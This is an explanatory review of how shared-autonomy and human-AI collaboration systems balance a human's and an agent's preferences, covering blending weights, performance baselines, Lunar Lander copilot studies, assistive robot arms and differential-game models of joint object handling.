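# Balancing human and AI agent preferences in joint decisions: methods and how they are tested

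## What is being balanced, and what a fair test compares

People now share many decisions with software that has its own objective. For example, a driver picks a road from a navigation app's suggestions, or a person with limited hand movement steers a robot arm that also steers itself. Each is a *joint decision*, meaning one action or plan that takes input from both a human and an artificial agent. The two inputs often conflict, and an *arbitration rule* then determines how much each counts. Research on these rules comes mainly from robotics, where the subject is usually called shared autonomy or shared control, but also from machine learning and game theory.

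*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who can reach her destination by three routes. She likes route 1 best, then route 2, then route 3. Choosing alone, with imperfect information, she takes route 1 in 90% of cases and mistakes route 2 for the best in the other 10%. Google Maps shows her only routes 1 and 3, which she never confuses, so with the app she always takes route 1.

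Unlike Alice, the app ranks route 3 above route 2, but it still helps her by removing the option she gets wrong. If it had removed route 1 instead, perhaps because its operator wants to keep traffic off that road, Alice would never take her best route, however carefully she chose.

### Policy, reward and utility

A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation to an action. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program receives a number, the *reward*, after each step, and training adjusts its policy to increase the total reward over time. A cleaning robot might gain a point for each piece of litter it collects and lose a fraction of a point for each minute of battery it uses. The designer chooses those numbers, which determine how much battery time the robot will use to collect a piece of litter. The *agent objective* is the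 reward, cost or value function that an agent's makers built or trained it to pursue. An agent's "preferences" here means only this objective and doesn't imply that the agent has a mind.

A *utility function* describes a chooser's preferences by giving higher numbers to the options they like better. In its simplest form it records only their order, so 3, 2, 1 describes Alice's ranking of the routes as well as 100, 2, 1 does. To measure how much better one option is than another, decision theorists use lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok therefore gets 0.75. Those two end points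 are arbitrary, so any rule that adds different parties' utilities needs a further assumption to make them comparable.

### Missing information and conflicting aims

A human and an agent may be combined because each has knowledge or abilities the other lacks, or because they have different aims. The two cases differ in whether the parties would still disagree if both had all the relevant facts. If a doctor and an image classifier disagree about a scan, a biopsy can settle the matter because both are aiming at the correct diagnosis. A driver who wants a quiet road and an app that minimises travel time will still favour different routes, even with perfect traffic data. Missing information therefore calls for pooling what each side knows, while conflicting aims require a decision about who gives way and by how much.

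Research on human-AI teams has mostly started with differences in knowledge. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) credits Hemmer and colleagues with identifying two sources of gain, asymmetry of information and asymmetry of capability. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reviews earlier work and lists differences in information, objectives, models of the world and output capabilities. Objectives are unlike the other items on that list. A good rule can exploit a difference in information without making anyone worse off, but a difference in objectives helps, as it helped Alice, only if the agent's ranking differs from the human's where the difference does no harm.

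Song and colleagues call a person *noisy* when she fails to recognise her own best option, and *misaligned* with the agent when their true rankings differ. A single choice does not reveal which explains it. If Alice takes route 2, she may have made a mistake, or her preferences may differ from those the app's designers assumed.

Many systems mix the two problems. An assistive robot arm combines the user's knowledge of which cup she wants with the robot's better control of the gripper. But the robot has to guess the cup from her first movements, and while its guess is wrong, it pulls towards an object she does not want. During that time she is struggling against an agent with a conflicting goal, although its designers meant it to have no goal but hers. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that arbitration should depend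 on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) applies the same idea by giving the person more authority when even the most likely goal explains their movements badly. Such rules mostly manage the robot's ignorance of one person's preference, even though they look like compromises between competing preferences.

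### Four families of arbitration rule

Most arbitration rules belong to one of four families, though hybrids are common.

- Blend the actions: the system averages the human's command and the agent's command, with weights, and executes the result.
- Weight the objectives: the system adds the human's utility (or cost) function to the agent's, with weights, and looks for the action that does best on the sum.
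- Restrict the options: the agent cuts the possibilities down to an *action set*, and the human chooses from it.
- Bargain or take turns: the two parties settle on an outcome by a negotiation rule, or control passes whole from one to the other.

Blending actions and weighting objectives sound alike but can give opposite results. If a car is heading for a tree and the human steers left while the agent steers right, averaging the two commands sends the car straight ahead. Weighting their objectives avoids the tree, because a crash scores badly for both parties and the sum therefore favours passing on one side or the other. However, this method requires someone to write down the human's objective, whereas blending needs only a joystick signal. *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory* (2023), on physical human-robot interaction, gives a simple example of objective weighting.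 The human and robot each have a cost function and may have different target positions. The weighted sum of their costs yields one shared target that is itself a mixture of the two.

Some designs don't fit neatly into one category. In *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026), the pair's joint utility is the human's utility when the system executes the human's action, the agent's utility when it executes the agent's action, and a blend when a measure of their disagreement falls between two thresholds. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) contrasts blending with policy shaping, in which the human's signal feeds into the agent's policy and the agent's output alone drives the robot. The balance is then implicit in the policy, and no single number represents it. According to the paper, users report less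 comfort with policy shaping than with blending, even though it performs better in certain scenarios.

### The human weight, and the trouble with alpha

For rules that do have an explicit balance, let the *human weight* w be the share that goes to the human's input or preferences, from 0 (the agent alone decides) to 1 (the human alone decides). With blended commands the formula is

u = w · u_human + (1 − w) · u_agent

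If the human's joystick command is 10 centimetres a second and the agent's is 2, a human weight of 0.75 gives a combined speed of 8. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) observes that the two weights sum to one, so there is only one number to choose, and that much of the shared-control literature consists of new heuristics for choosing it, based on factors such as smoothness of motion, the operator's reliability and confidence in the robot's planned path.

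Most papers write the balance as α, but in some α is the agent's share of control and in others it is the user's. It is the agent's share in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), where an α of 0.8 leaves the user a fifth of the control. The review by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, and the experiment in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) also use α this way. α is the user's share in *Situational Confidence Assistance*, where the same value leaves the user four fifths, and in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), which covers robot arms controlled through a brain-computer interface.

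| Source | What α multiplies | Human weight w | What determines the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadi and colleagues | Agent's command | 1 − α | A fixed value, or one that adapts to confidence or safety |
| *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* | Robot's command | 1 − α | Robot's confidence in its guess of the user's goal; w never falls below 0.2 |
| *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* | Robot's command | 1 − α | The user, at any point in the task |
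| *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* | Human's command | α | Robot's confidence; w rises as confidence falls |
| *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* | User's command | α | Confidence in the user's intent, with a minimum w to suit the individual |

Even after conversion, w can be misleading. In the *Sense of Agency* experiment, the user and the robot share control only over the direction of movement. The user still controls speed with the joystick, and away from the goal the arm stops when the user lets go, so the user keeps a veto even when w is 0. A shortlisting tool has no w in this sense, because the human makes the whole of the final choice from a menu the agent has drawn up. The balance depends instead on the length of the menu, which ranges from a single item, where the agent effectively decides, to every option, where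 the human does.

### Two baselines

Whether a joint decision counts as good depends on the baseline. The *human-only baseline* is the human's performance without the agent, and the *agent-only baseline* is the agent's performance without the human. *Augmentation* means that the joint decision beats the human-only baseline. *Complementarity* means that it beats both baselines. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call augmentation "human augmentation" and complementarity "human-AI synergy".

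Suppose the human scores 70 out of 100 alone, the agent scores 80 alone, and together they score 76. This is augmentation without complementarity, because the pair does better than the human alone but worse than the agent alone. The system would look like a success if the pair were compared only with the human, but including the agent's score raises the question of why the human is involved.

A rule can also reach 76 without any information about which of them is right. If it follows the human on a random 40% of cases and the agent on the other 60%, its expected score is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 80 = 76. To score above 80, the rule must favour the human specifically on cases where the agent errs, and how much it can gain depends on how far their errors overlap. Choosing perfectly between their two answers yields 80 if the human also gets all 20 of the agent's errors wrong, and 100 if their errors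 never coincide.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that produced both augmentation and complementarity with the same interface, the same pool of participants and the same AI accuracy of 73%. On fake hotel reviews, humans alone reached 55% and the pair reached 69%, which is augmentation only. On bird photographs, humans alone reached 81% and the pair reached 90%, which is complementarity. To explain the difference, Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

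Researchers do not always report the agent-only baseline. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later synthesis, finds augmentation on average but no complementarity. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes come with a test of the AI alone. The omission matters most when the agent is the stronger party. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) criticised earlier studies of AI explanations in which the team improved with explanations but the AI alone was significantly more accurate than the team. Vaccaro and colleagues grant that augmentation is still a reasonable target where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Some tasks lack a baseline because one party cannot perform them alone.

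### Whose utility is scored

The baselines described so far assume a score that everyone accepts. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by defining complementarity as a yes-or-no property of prediction tasks and measuring errors against the true answers. There is a true answer to which species of bird is in a photograph, but not to which route to take. Once the parties want different things, whoever designs the test must also decide whose utility counts as performance.

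In a hypothetical case, a driver likes a river road best, a navigation app's objective favours the motorway, and together they settle on the back streets. Weighing the driver's preferences against the app's objective numerically assumes that their scales are comparable.

| Who decides | Route | Driver's utility | App's objective | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | River road | 100 | 60 | 80 |
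| App alone | Motorway | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Both | Back streets | 75 | 90 | 82.5 |

The joint decision is worse than the driver's own choice when scored by her utility, so it does not even achieve augmentation. It achieves augmentation without complementarity when scored by the app's objective, and complementarity when scored by the average of the two. But that average gives the human a weight of 0.5, and if the evaluator raises the weight to 0.6, the river road wins by 84 to 81. An evaluator who combines the two scales therefore takes a position on the balance being tested.

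If a human always finds her own best option, no compromise over the same options can improve her result on her own scale. Augmentation by that measure is possible only if she sometimes errs or the agent brings information or skill she lacks. Alice gained ten percentage points because her choices were noisy. Song and colleagues treat the agent's solo performance as not well defined in their setting, because it depends on how well the agent meets the human's preferences. They ask instead whether every type of user does better with the tool than without it, a standard they call *uplift*.

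Sharing a score does not fully remove the difficulty of balancing preferences. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people play an interception game in which human and agent collected moving targets for one team total. Each participant tried two of five agents and said which they preferred. The agent that ignored the human's plans scored more points of its own than any other agent, and with few targets on the screen it also produced the highest team total. But participants chose it in only 20% of its pairings with few targets and 23% with many. They tended to prefer agents whose scores were close to their own, while neither the human's score nor the agent's did much to predict their choices by itself. The players evidently wanted a fair part in the work as well as points, and the team total measured only points.

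## A pilot and a copilot landing a simulated spacecraft

Lunar Lander is a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags by firing a main engine and two side thrusters. Researchers use it to test shared control because a person can see the flags but tends to crash, while a program can learn to fly steadily without being told where to land. The joint decision is which thrusters to fire, and the pair makes it up to 50 times a second.

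### Blending two commands

A common arbitration rule for such tasks is linear blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa formalised in 2013. It takes a weighted average of the human's and the agent's commands. Designers often tie w, the weight on the human's command, to the agent's confidence in its guess of the user's goal. Schaff and Walter point out in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) that this guess tends to become reliable only when the user is already close to the goal, which leaves less for the robot to help with.

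Averaging can also turn two safe commands into a crash, as with the car and the tree, and unequal weights may not prevent it. Suppose a drone will reach a pillar in one second, and the pillar blocks 40 centimetres on either side of the drone's path. The pilot steers left at 50 centimetres a second and the copilot steers right at the same speed. Either command alone clears the pillar by 10 centimetres. If w is the pilot's weight, the blend moves the drone (w − 0.5) metres to the left, so equal weights send it into the pillar. With w at 0.75 it moves only 25 centimetres to the left and still hits. Every w between 0.1 and 0.9 causes a crash, so the blend is safe only when one party has almost complete control. Greater confidence about the goal doesn't solve the problem, because the copilot may have the right destination and still steer round the other side of the pillar.

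### The closest acceptable action

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) made the system choose one whole action instead of averaging. Their lander has six actions: steer left, steer right or don't steer, each with the main engine on or off. For each action a, a neural network learns a value, Q(a), which estimates the total future reward if the lander takes that action now. This form of reinforcement learning is called Q-learning.

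The copilot's reward penalises speed and tilt throughout the flight. At the end, it adds a large bonus for landing at the intended site or a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds. The network's inputs are the lander's position, speed and angle, whether its legs are touching the ground, and the pilot's current command. They do not include the landing site, which the game picks at random for each flight and marks with flags on the pilot's screen. The copilot can therefore infer the site only from the pilot's commands, which tend to push the lander towards it.

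The system turns the values and the pilot's command into one action as follows.

1. It subtracts the value of the worst action from every value: Q′(a) = Q(a) − min Q.
2. It keeps each action whose Q′ is at least (1 − α) times the Q′ of the best action.
3. From those it executes the action most similar to the pilot's command. Similarity is the number of controls (steering and main engine) on which the two agree.

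Here α is the system's *tolerance* for poor commands. At 0 only the best action is allowed, and at 1 every action is allowed, so the lander always executes the pilot's command. Like w, α gives the human more control as it increases, but it is not the human's share of control, because the lander never executes part of a command.

The user study set α to 0.6, so an action's Q′ had to be at least 40% of the best Q′. In the invented example below, the lander is falling too fast and the pilot steers left without braking. The best Q′ is 50, so the threshold is 20.

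| Action | Q | Q′ | Passes? | Controls that match the pilot's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, engine off (the pilot's command) | −18 | 12 | No | 2 |
| Left, engine on | 4 | 34 | Yes | 1 |
| No steering, engine on | 20 | 50 | Yes | 0 |
| Right, engine off | −30 | 0 | No | 1 |

The system rejects the pilot's command and executes "left, engine on", which keeps the steering and adds braking. At a tolerance of 0.8, the threshold would drop to 10 and the pilot's command would pass. At 0.3, the threshold would rise to 35 and the lander would brake without steering.

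The subtraction in step 1 keeps the rule working when all the values are negative. Without it, if the best action were worth −10, the threshold would be four tenths of that, or −4, and no action would reach it. But the subtraction also makes the test depend on the worst option. If "right, engine off" were worth −1,000 instead of −30, the pilot's command would have a Q′ of 982 against a threshold of 408, and the system would allow it even though the command was just as bad as before. A fixed tolerance therefore does not guarantee a fixed level of safety.

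Twelve people took part in the user study. After 20 practice flights, each flew 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers made the lander's legs sturdier because the standard game is too hard for most people. They also set the tolerance at 0.6 to suit the game's difficulty and an average player's skill. Players still had some control over the balance, because tolerance fell to 0 whenever they pressed nothing, and an extra key let them deliberately ask for no thrust.

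Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot than alone. The pairs also landed significantly more often than the copilot did by itself, but they crashed significantly more often too. Reddy and colleagues plot these rates but don't give the percentages. Players said the copilot helped them avoid crashes but was somewhat inconsistent and steadied the lander too aggressively, which slowed the descent. This complaint reflects a small misalignment, since the copilot's reward penalises speed and the players wanted to land quickly.

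### The missing landing site

Reddy and colleagues give exact figures for simulated humans. Their "laggy" pilot is a skilled program that repeats its previous action 85% of the time, as a person with slow reactions might. Their "noisy" pilot is the same kind of program, but it occasionally presses the wrong key.

| Who flies | Landed at the site | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | 2.6% | 15.6% |
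| Laggy pilot alone | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| Laggy pilot with copilot | 28.7% | 18.6% |
| Noisy pilot alone | 15.0% | 70.0% |
| Noisy pilot with copilot | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Skilled program with the site's coordinates | 72.0% | 3.0% |

The simulated pairs show the same pattern as the human ones. They beat both baselines on landings, which is complementarity, but only the human-only baseline on crashes. The laggy pair landed 26.1 percentage points more often than the copilot alone and crashed 3.0 points more often, so it did better overall unless one crash outweighs about nine landings. That weighting might be reasonable for an aircraft with passengers, but not for a video game.

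The copilot rarely lands correctly on its own because it doesn't know where the landing site is. About 82% of its solo flights ended with neither a crash nor a correct landing, so the agent-only baseline is very easy to beat on landings. The program in the last row of the table is a harder baseline. It receives the site's coordinates and lands 72% of the time, far more often than either pair. If the pilot could click on the landing site, the best arrangement in this game would be to do that and let the program fly.

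Reddy and colleagues reply that some goals are hard to specify in advance but easy to judge afterwards. They also tested an intermediate method for tasks with a known set of possible goals. The copilot estimates the landing site from the pilot's inputs, then uses that estimate. With the laggy pilot, this worked better than feeding raw key presses to the network, especially when the copilot also had a roughly correct model of how the pilot behaves.

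A third simulated pilot only fires the side thruster that pushes towards the flags, and never brakes. It did best with a tolerance of 0, where the copilot makes every control choice, whereas the laggy and noisy pilots did best at around 0.5. But even at 0 the pilot influences where the lander goes, because the network's values depend on the pilot's key presses. The tolerance therefore doesn't measure all of a person's influence, since a person can supply the goal without directly choosing any actions.

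Reddy and colleagues repeated the test with four people and a real quadrotor drone. The task was to land on a pad with the camera facing one of four objects. The copilot had the pad's position but no information about which object to face. The user had full control while pressing a key (tolerance 1), and the copilot had full control otherwise (tolerance 0). Users typically turned the drone to face the object and then left the flying to the copilot. As before, the pairs landed successfully more often than either party alone, but crashed more often than the copilot alone. The researchers describe this evidence as mainly anecdotal because there were only four participants.

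Schaff and Walter note that the tolerance rule also has practical limits, since it needs a fixed list of separate actions and the copilot must be retrained for each task. In their own design, the copilot adds a correction to the human's command. Training makes the average correction as small as possible while keeping a general score, such as one for not crashing, above a threshold that sets the balance between the two. If corrections were not kept small, a copilot could avoid every collision by cancelling all the human's commands and staying still. Because the general score does not depend on a destination, one copilot could assist both with landing and with flying to a target in mid-air.

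### Adding noise to the pilot's command

*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a copilot built from a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Such a network is trained to remove random noise that has been added to examples. The researchers used the control actions of an expert program that had flown to many different sites, and deleted the sites from the records. In use, the copilot adds noise to the pilot's command and then removes it, which pulls the command towards actions that the expert took in similar situations.

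The noisy command is

√k · (pilot's command) + √(1 − k) · (random noise)

where k falls from 1 towards 0 as the copilot adds more noise. The balance depends on the *forward diffusion ratio*, γ, which is the fraction of the full 50 noising steps that the copilot uses. When γ is 0 the pilot's command passes through unchanged. At 0.4 the copilot takes 20 steps of noising and 20 of cleaning. At 1 the noise wipes out the command, and the result is a typical expert action for some site or other. The pilot's influence falls as γ rises, although a γ of 0.4 doesn't amount to a human weight of 0.6.

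This method should handle the pillar better than averaging does. Expert actions near an obstacle would form two groups, passing on the left and passing on the right, with almost nothing in between. With moderate noise, a clumsy command to go left would usually end up in the left-hand group, but with too much noise it could end up in either.

Yoneda and colleagues tested the copilot at three levels of assistance, using simulated pilots on a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls. Each cell gives the percentage of flights that landed at the site, then the percentage that crashed or flew out of bounds.

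| Simulated pilot | None (γ = 0) | Partial (γ = 0.4) | Full (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 21% / 28% | 68% / 8% | 29% / 18% |
| Laggy | 21% / 77% | 75% / 10% | 26% / 16% |
| Expert | 78% / 12% | 79% / 8% | 29% / 15% |

Full assistance serves as an agent-only baseline because it keeps nothing of the pilot's command. For the noisy and laggy pilots, partial assistance led to more landings and fewer crashes than either no assistance or full assistance, which the 2018 copilot had not achieved. Assistance barely increased landings for the expert pilot, which has the landing site's coordinates. In another task, pushing a block to one of two targets with a simulated robot arm, assistance with γ at 0.2 lowered the expert's success rate from 99% to 95%.

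The copilot is trained to imitate an expert program, which requires neither a reward nor a human pilot. But the expert learned from a reward, and the researchers kept only its successful flights, so someone's idea of good flying still influences the copilot through those examples.

Seventeen people also flew the lander with and without this copilot, and nobody told them which was which. Alone they landed on 1.8% of flights and crashed on 98.2%. With the copilot they landed on 32.4% and crashed on 61.2%. That is a large augmentation, though the copilot worked much better with the simulated pilots. The evidence for complementarity is weak. The human study did not test the copilot alone, and the nearest substitute is full assistance in the simulations, which landed on 26% to 29% of flights and crashed on 13% to 18%. On that rough comparison, the people and the copilot together landed only slightly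 more often than the copilot would have alone, and crashed more than three times as often.

A test on a real robot arm went better, partly because the task was easier. Fourteen people used joysticks to place a ring on one of two posts. They succeeded in 89% of attempts alone and 100% with the copilot, and the average attempt dropped from 209 steps to 144. Participants rated the assisted arm higher on every quality except responsiveness. Yoneda and colleagues suspect that when users steered away from both posts, the copilot's strong corrections made it seem to disregard them.

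### A floor under the human's share

Most assistive robot arms have to guess the user's goal, although some try to change it. The robot in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* finds the objects on a table with a camera on its wrist and gives each one a confidence score:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

Agreement measures how closely the user's joystick command points towards the object, and distance is how far the gripper is from it. The robot moves towards the object with the highest score. Its share of control rises with that score up to the cap of 0.8, so a user who is steering keeps at least 0.2. The designers set the cap because earlier studies found that users like to keep control and correct the robot. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes control.

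One task in the study tested what happens when the robot guesses the user's goal wrong. Eighteen people had to grasp an object that stood behind two others. In one condition, the robot's fixed list of goals contained only the two front objects, so it was confident and wrong throughout. When the robot's share of control is at its cap of 0.8, a user who pushes directly against an equally strong robot command only slows the arm, which keeps moving the robot's way at 60% of the commanded speed (0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6). But pushing back also lowers the agreement score, which should return some control to the user.

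Users eventually achieved their goals, and the researchers credit the cap, which left users some control even when the robot guessed wrong. But the robot with the incomplete list was significantly worse than an ordinary joystick with no assistance. Frustration averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 for the plain joystick and 2.1 for the version that found the objects by camera. None of the 18 users preferred the robot with the incomplete list.

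A good guess doesn't satisfy every user either. In a simple pick-and-place task, the camera-guided robot saved significant time and effort compared with the plain joystick, but three of the 18 participants preferred the joystick in every task.

Whether users know the robot's guess about their goal also matters. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, told 25 users which object the robot was currently aiming for, either on a screen or through headphones. The robot's guess then matched the user's real goal more of the time and changed less often. Listing the confidence for every candidate object did not significantly improve either measure further. The blending rule was the same in all conditions, so the gains came from users giving clearer commands once they knew what the robot was aiming for.

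### Steering a general-purpose robot model

Newer robots often run on a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. This kind of agent is given the goal, but it may carry out the wrong task or get stuck when objects are in unfamiliar places. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let people correct such a model with a gamepad and compared three arbitration rules. Under all three, the model has full control when the user isn't moving the stick. The rules differ in how much weight the user's input gets when the user is moving it.

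- Under *takeover* w is 1, as it was for the quadrotor pilots. (Other systems pass control over whole when the two policies diverge far enough.)
- Under *equal blending* w is 0.5.
- Under *agreement-based blending* w = 1 / (1 + e^(6c)), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two commands.

Under the third rule, the user's weight w is almost 0 when the two commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and almost 1 when they point in opposite directions. It rises steeply, from about 0.05 at 60 degrees to about 0.95 at 120 degrees.

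Fourteen people used each method on two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also used each on two tasks with a real arm. Workload scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Method | Success, simulated | Success, real arm | Workload, simulated | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Human alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
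| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

On the real arm, all three rules beat both baselines by wide margins, and users were steering less than half the time. In simulation, only agreement-based blending was significantly better than the human alone. Equal blending matched the human's success rate, probably because one task required users to give commands opposite to the model's for a long time. With equal weights, two opposite commands of the same size cancel out and the arm stops.

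Agreement-based blending can still steer the arm into the pillar. If the user steers 45 degrees to the left and the model 45 degrees to the right, the two commands are at right angles, w is 0.5, and the arm goes straight ahead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in both blending rules, but say that in practice users of the agreement-based version can back the arm away by pushing directly against the model's movement. Takeover avoids this problem because the system never mixes the two commands.

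The agent-only baseline is also low here, but for a different reason than in Lunar Lander. The simulated tasks came from a benchmark designed to expose the model's weaknesses by changing layouts and instructions. Zhou and colleagues also used a benchmark on which the model already completed 91.3% of the steps it attempted. An expert user with agreement-based blending raised that by 3.6 percentage points, to 94.9%, while steering only 14% of the time. A human alone scored 47.4% under that benchmark's standard time limit and 86.8% with three times as long, so the pair still beat both baselines.

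Users did not always prefer the method that scored highest. Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who had extensive experience of controlling robot arms. Shared control raised his success rate in simulation and made him about 16% faster on the real arm without lowering his success rate. He still ranked full manual control first in both settings, and on the real arm he found it less work than any of the three rules.

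### Blending as a way to train the robot

Sharing control can also affect what the robot later does alone. Developers often train a robot by letting it attempt a task while a person watches and corrects it, and then using the corrections as training data. Usually the person takes over completely during a correction. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, blended the two commands instead. The robot's share was the product of two terms, one based on its agreement with the person and the other on how familiar the situation was from its training data. Both terms have the form

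f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − m − 0.5)))

where x is the agreement or familiarity and m is how hard the person pushes, from 0 to 1. If agreement and familiarity are both perfect, a light push of 0.2 settles at a human weight of about 0.09, while a full push brings it above 0.99. The person can therefore regain control by pushing harder, with a short delay because the system smooths the changes.

After five rounds of corrections by two of the researchers, the robot successfully scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of its solo attempts, compared with 15% after training with full takeover. It successfully put a can in a cupboard in 70% of attempts, compared with 40%. The advantage shrank when 14 novices supplied the corrections, but blending still did better in three of four comparisons.

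Smith and colleagues also tried a fixed weight of 0.5 on a simulated coffee-making task. After three rounds with this weight, the robot succeeded in 15% of solo attempts, compared with 27% for the adaptive rule and 5% for full takeover. With the fixed weight, a person needed 1.15 seconds to bring the arm's movement close to what they were asking for, compared with 0.20 seconds with the adaptive rule.

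Takeover gave the best live results on Zhou and colleagues' real robot arm, but here it produced weaker training data than blending. Smith and colleagues suggest this is because blending made the start and end of each correction 57% smoother and kept the robot's movements closer to those it had already learned.

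## A person and a robot moving one object

A worker and a robot arm can carry a large panel together, each holding one side. They jointly decide where the panel goes from moment to moment by pushing on it. Their targets may differ. For example, the robot might be following a planned path to an exact position while the worker wants to take the panel around an obstacle that the plan left out. Engineers often handle this case by weighting the two parties' objectives.

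### Two costs and a shared target

A sensor on the robot's wrist measures the person's force. The controller calculates a force for the robot, adds it to the person's, and moves the arm as a virtual object with a chosen mass and friction would move under the combined force. This lets engineers treat the task as a *differential game*, in which two players act continuously on the same moving system.

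*Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory* gives each player a cost for missing its target and a cost for effort. In one dimension, leaving out a small penalty for speed, the human's cost is

J_h = ∫ [q_h · (x − t_h)² + r_h · u_h²] dt

where x is the object's position, t_h is the human's target and u_h is the human's force. The number q_h sets the price of a miss, r_h sets the price of effort, and the integral adds up the cost over time. The robot's cost, J_r, has the same form with its own target, force and prices.

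In the *cooperative* game, both players minimise the same weighted sum:

J = w · J_h + (1 − w) · J_r

This sum has one best resting point, which is a weighted mix of the two targets:

shared target = [w · q_h · t_h + (1 − w) · q_r · t_r] / [w · q_h + (1 − w) · q_r]

The penalties on effort don't affect where the object comes to rest, but they do affect who moves it. If both players have the same effort penalty, the human supplies a share 1 − w of the total force. If their penalties for missing their targets are also equal, a w of 0.8 puts the shared target four fifths of the way from the robot's target to the human's, and the robot supplies four fifths of the force. At a w of 0.2, the human has to supply four fifths of the force, even though the shared target is much closer to the robot's.

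### Why equal weights can give 8 instead of 5

Suppose the human wants to stop an object at 0 on a ruler and the robot's target is 10 centimetres. A miss costs the human 1 per squared centimetre and costs the robot 4. With w at 0.5, the cost of resting at x is

0.5 · x² + 0.5 · 4 · (x − 10)²

This is lowest at x = 8, where it equals 40. At the midpoint, 5, it equals 62.5. The weights are equal, but the robot's cost is on a larger scale, so the compromise lies much closer to the robot's target.

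| Human weight w | Shared target, both costs scaled 1 | Shared target, robot's cost scaled 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.1 |

With the larger scale, w has to be 0.8 to reach the midpoint. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a system gives the human "80% of the weight" unless they know how the designers scaled the two costs.

One simulation in *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory* shows the same effect. The human's target was 1 metre, the robot's was 0.5 metres, and the robot's penalty for a miss was a tenth of the human's. The two had comparable influence when w was about 0.1. By the formula above, equal weights would have put the shared target at 0.95 metres, almost at the human's.

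### Estimating a person's cost from movement

A robot's designer can look up the robot's cost function but has to infer the person's. The usual method is *inverse optimal control*. *Individual Human Behavior Identification Using an Inverse Reinforcement Learning Method*, by Inga, Köpf and colleagues, describes this as finding the parameters of a cost function that explains observed behaviour. *Inverse Optimal Control for the identification of human objective* (2022) applies the method to a person reaching for a target while holding a robot that responds passively.

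In the simple model above, a person acting alone pulls with a force of √(q_h/r_h) for each metre between the object and her target. If she pulls with 4.5 newtons when the object is 10 centimetres away from the target, that is 45 newtons per metre, so q_h/r_h is about 2,000. Her weights could be 1 for missing the target (q_h) and 0.0005 for effort (r_h), or 4 and 0.002. She would move the same way with either pair, but in a weighted sum with the robot's cost function, hers would count four times as much with the second pair.

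A person's movements show how she trades accuracy against effort, but not how the scale of her cost function compares with anyone else's. Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi (2023), in *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, note that a cost function recovered from movements can be multiplied by any positive number without changing the movements it predicts, and they set the human's weight on position error to 1.

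The compromise depends on how the two parties' penalties are scaled relative to each other. The robot's penalty per unit of effort is 0.0001, a fifth of the human's 0.0005. If a miss carries a penalty of 1 for both parties, equal weights put the shared target at 5 on the ruler. If a unit of effort must carry the same penalty for both instead, all of the robot's penalties are multiplied by five and the shared target moves to 8.3. This rescaling doesn't change how either party would behave alone, so measuring their solo behaviour can't show which scaling is right. Some bargaining solutions avoid the choice because their result stays the same when either party's penalties are rescaled.

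The choice of units can also make the weights misleading. Franceschi and colleagues take the small weight on effort to mean that people care more about accuracy than about effort. But with distance in metres and force in newtons, the penalty is 0.01 for being 10 centimetres off and 0.05 for pushing with 10 newtons.

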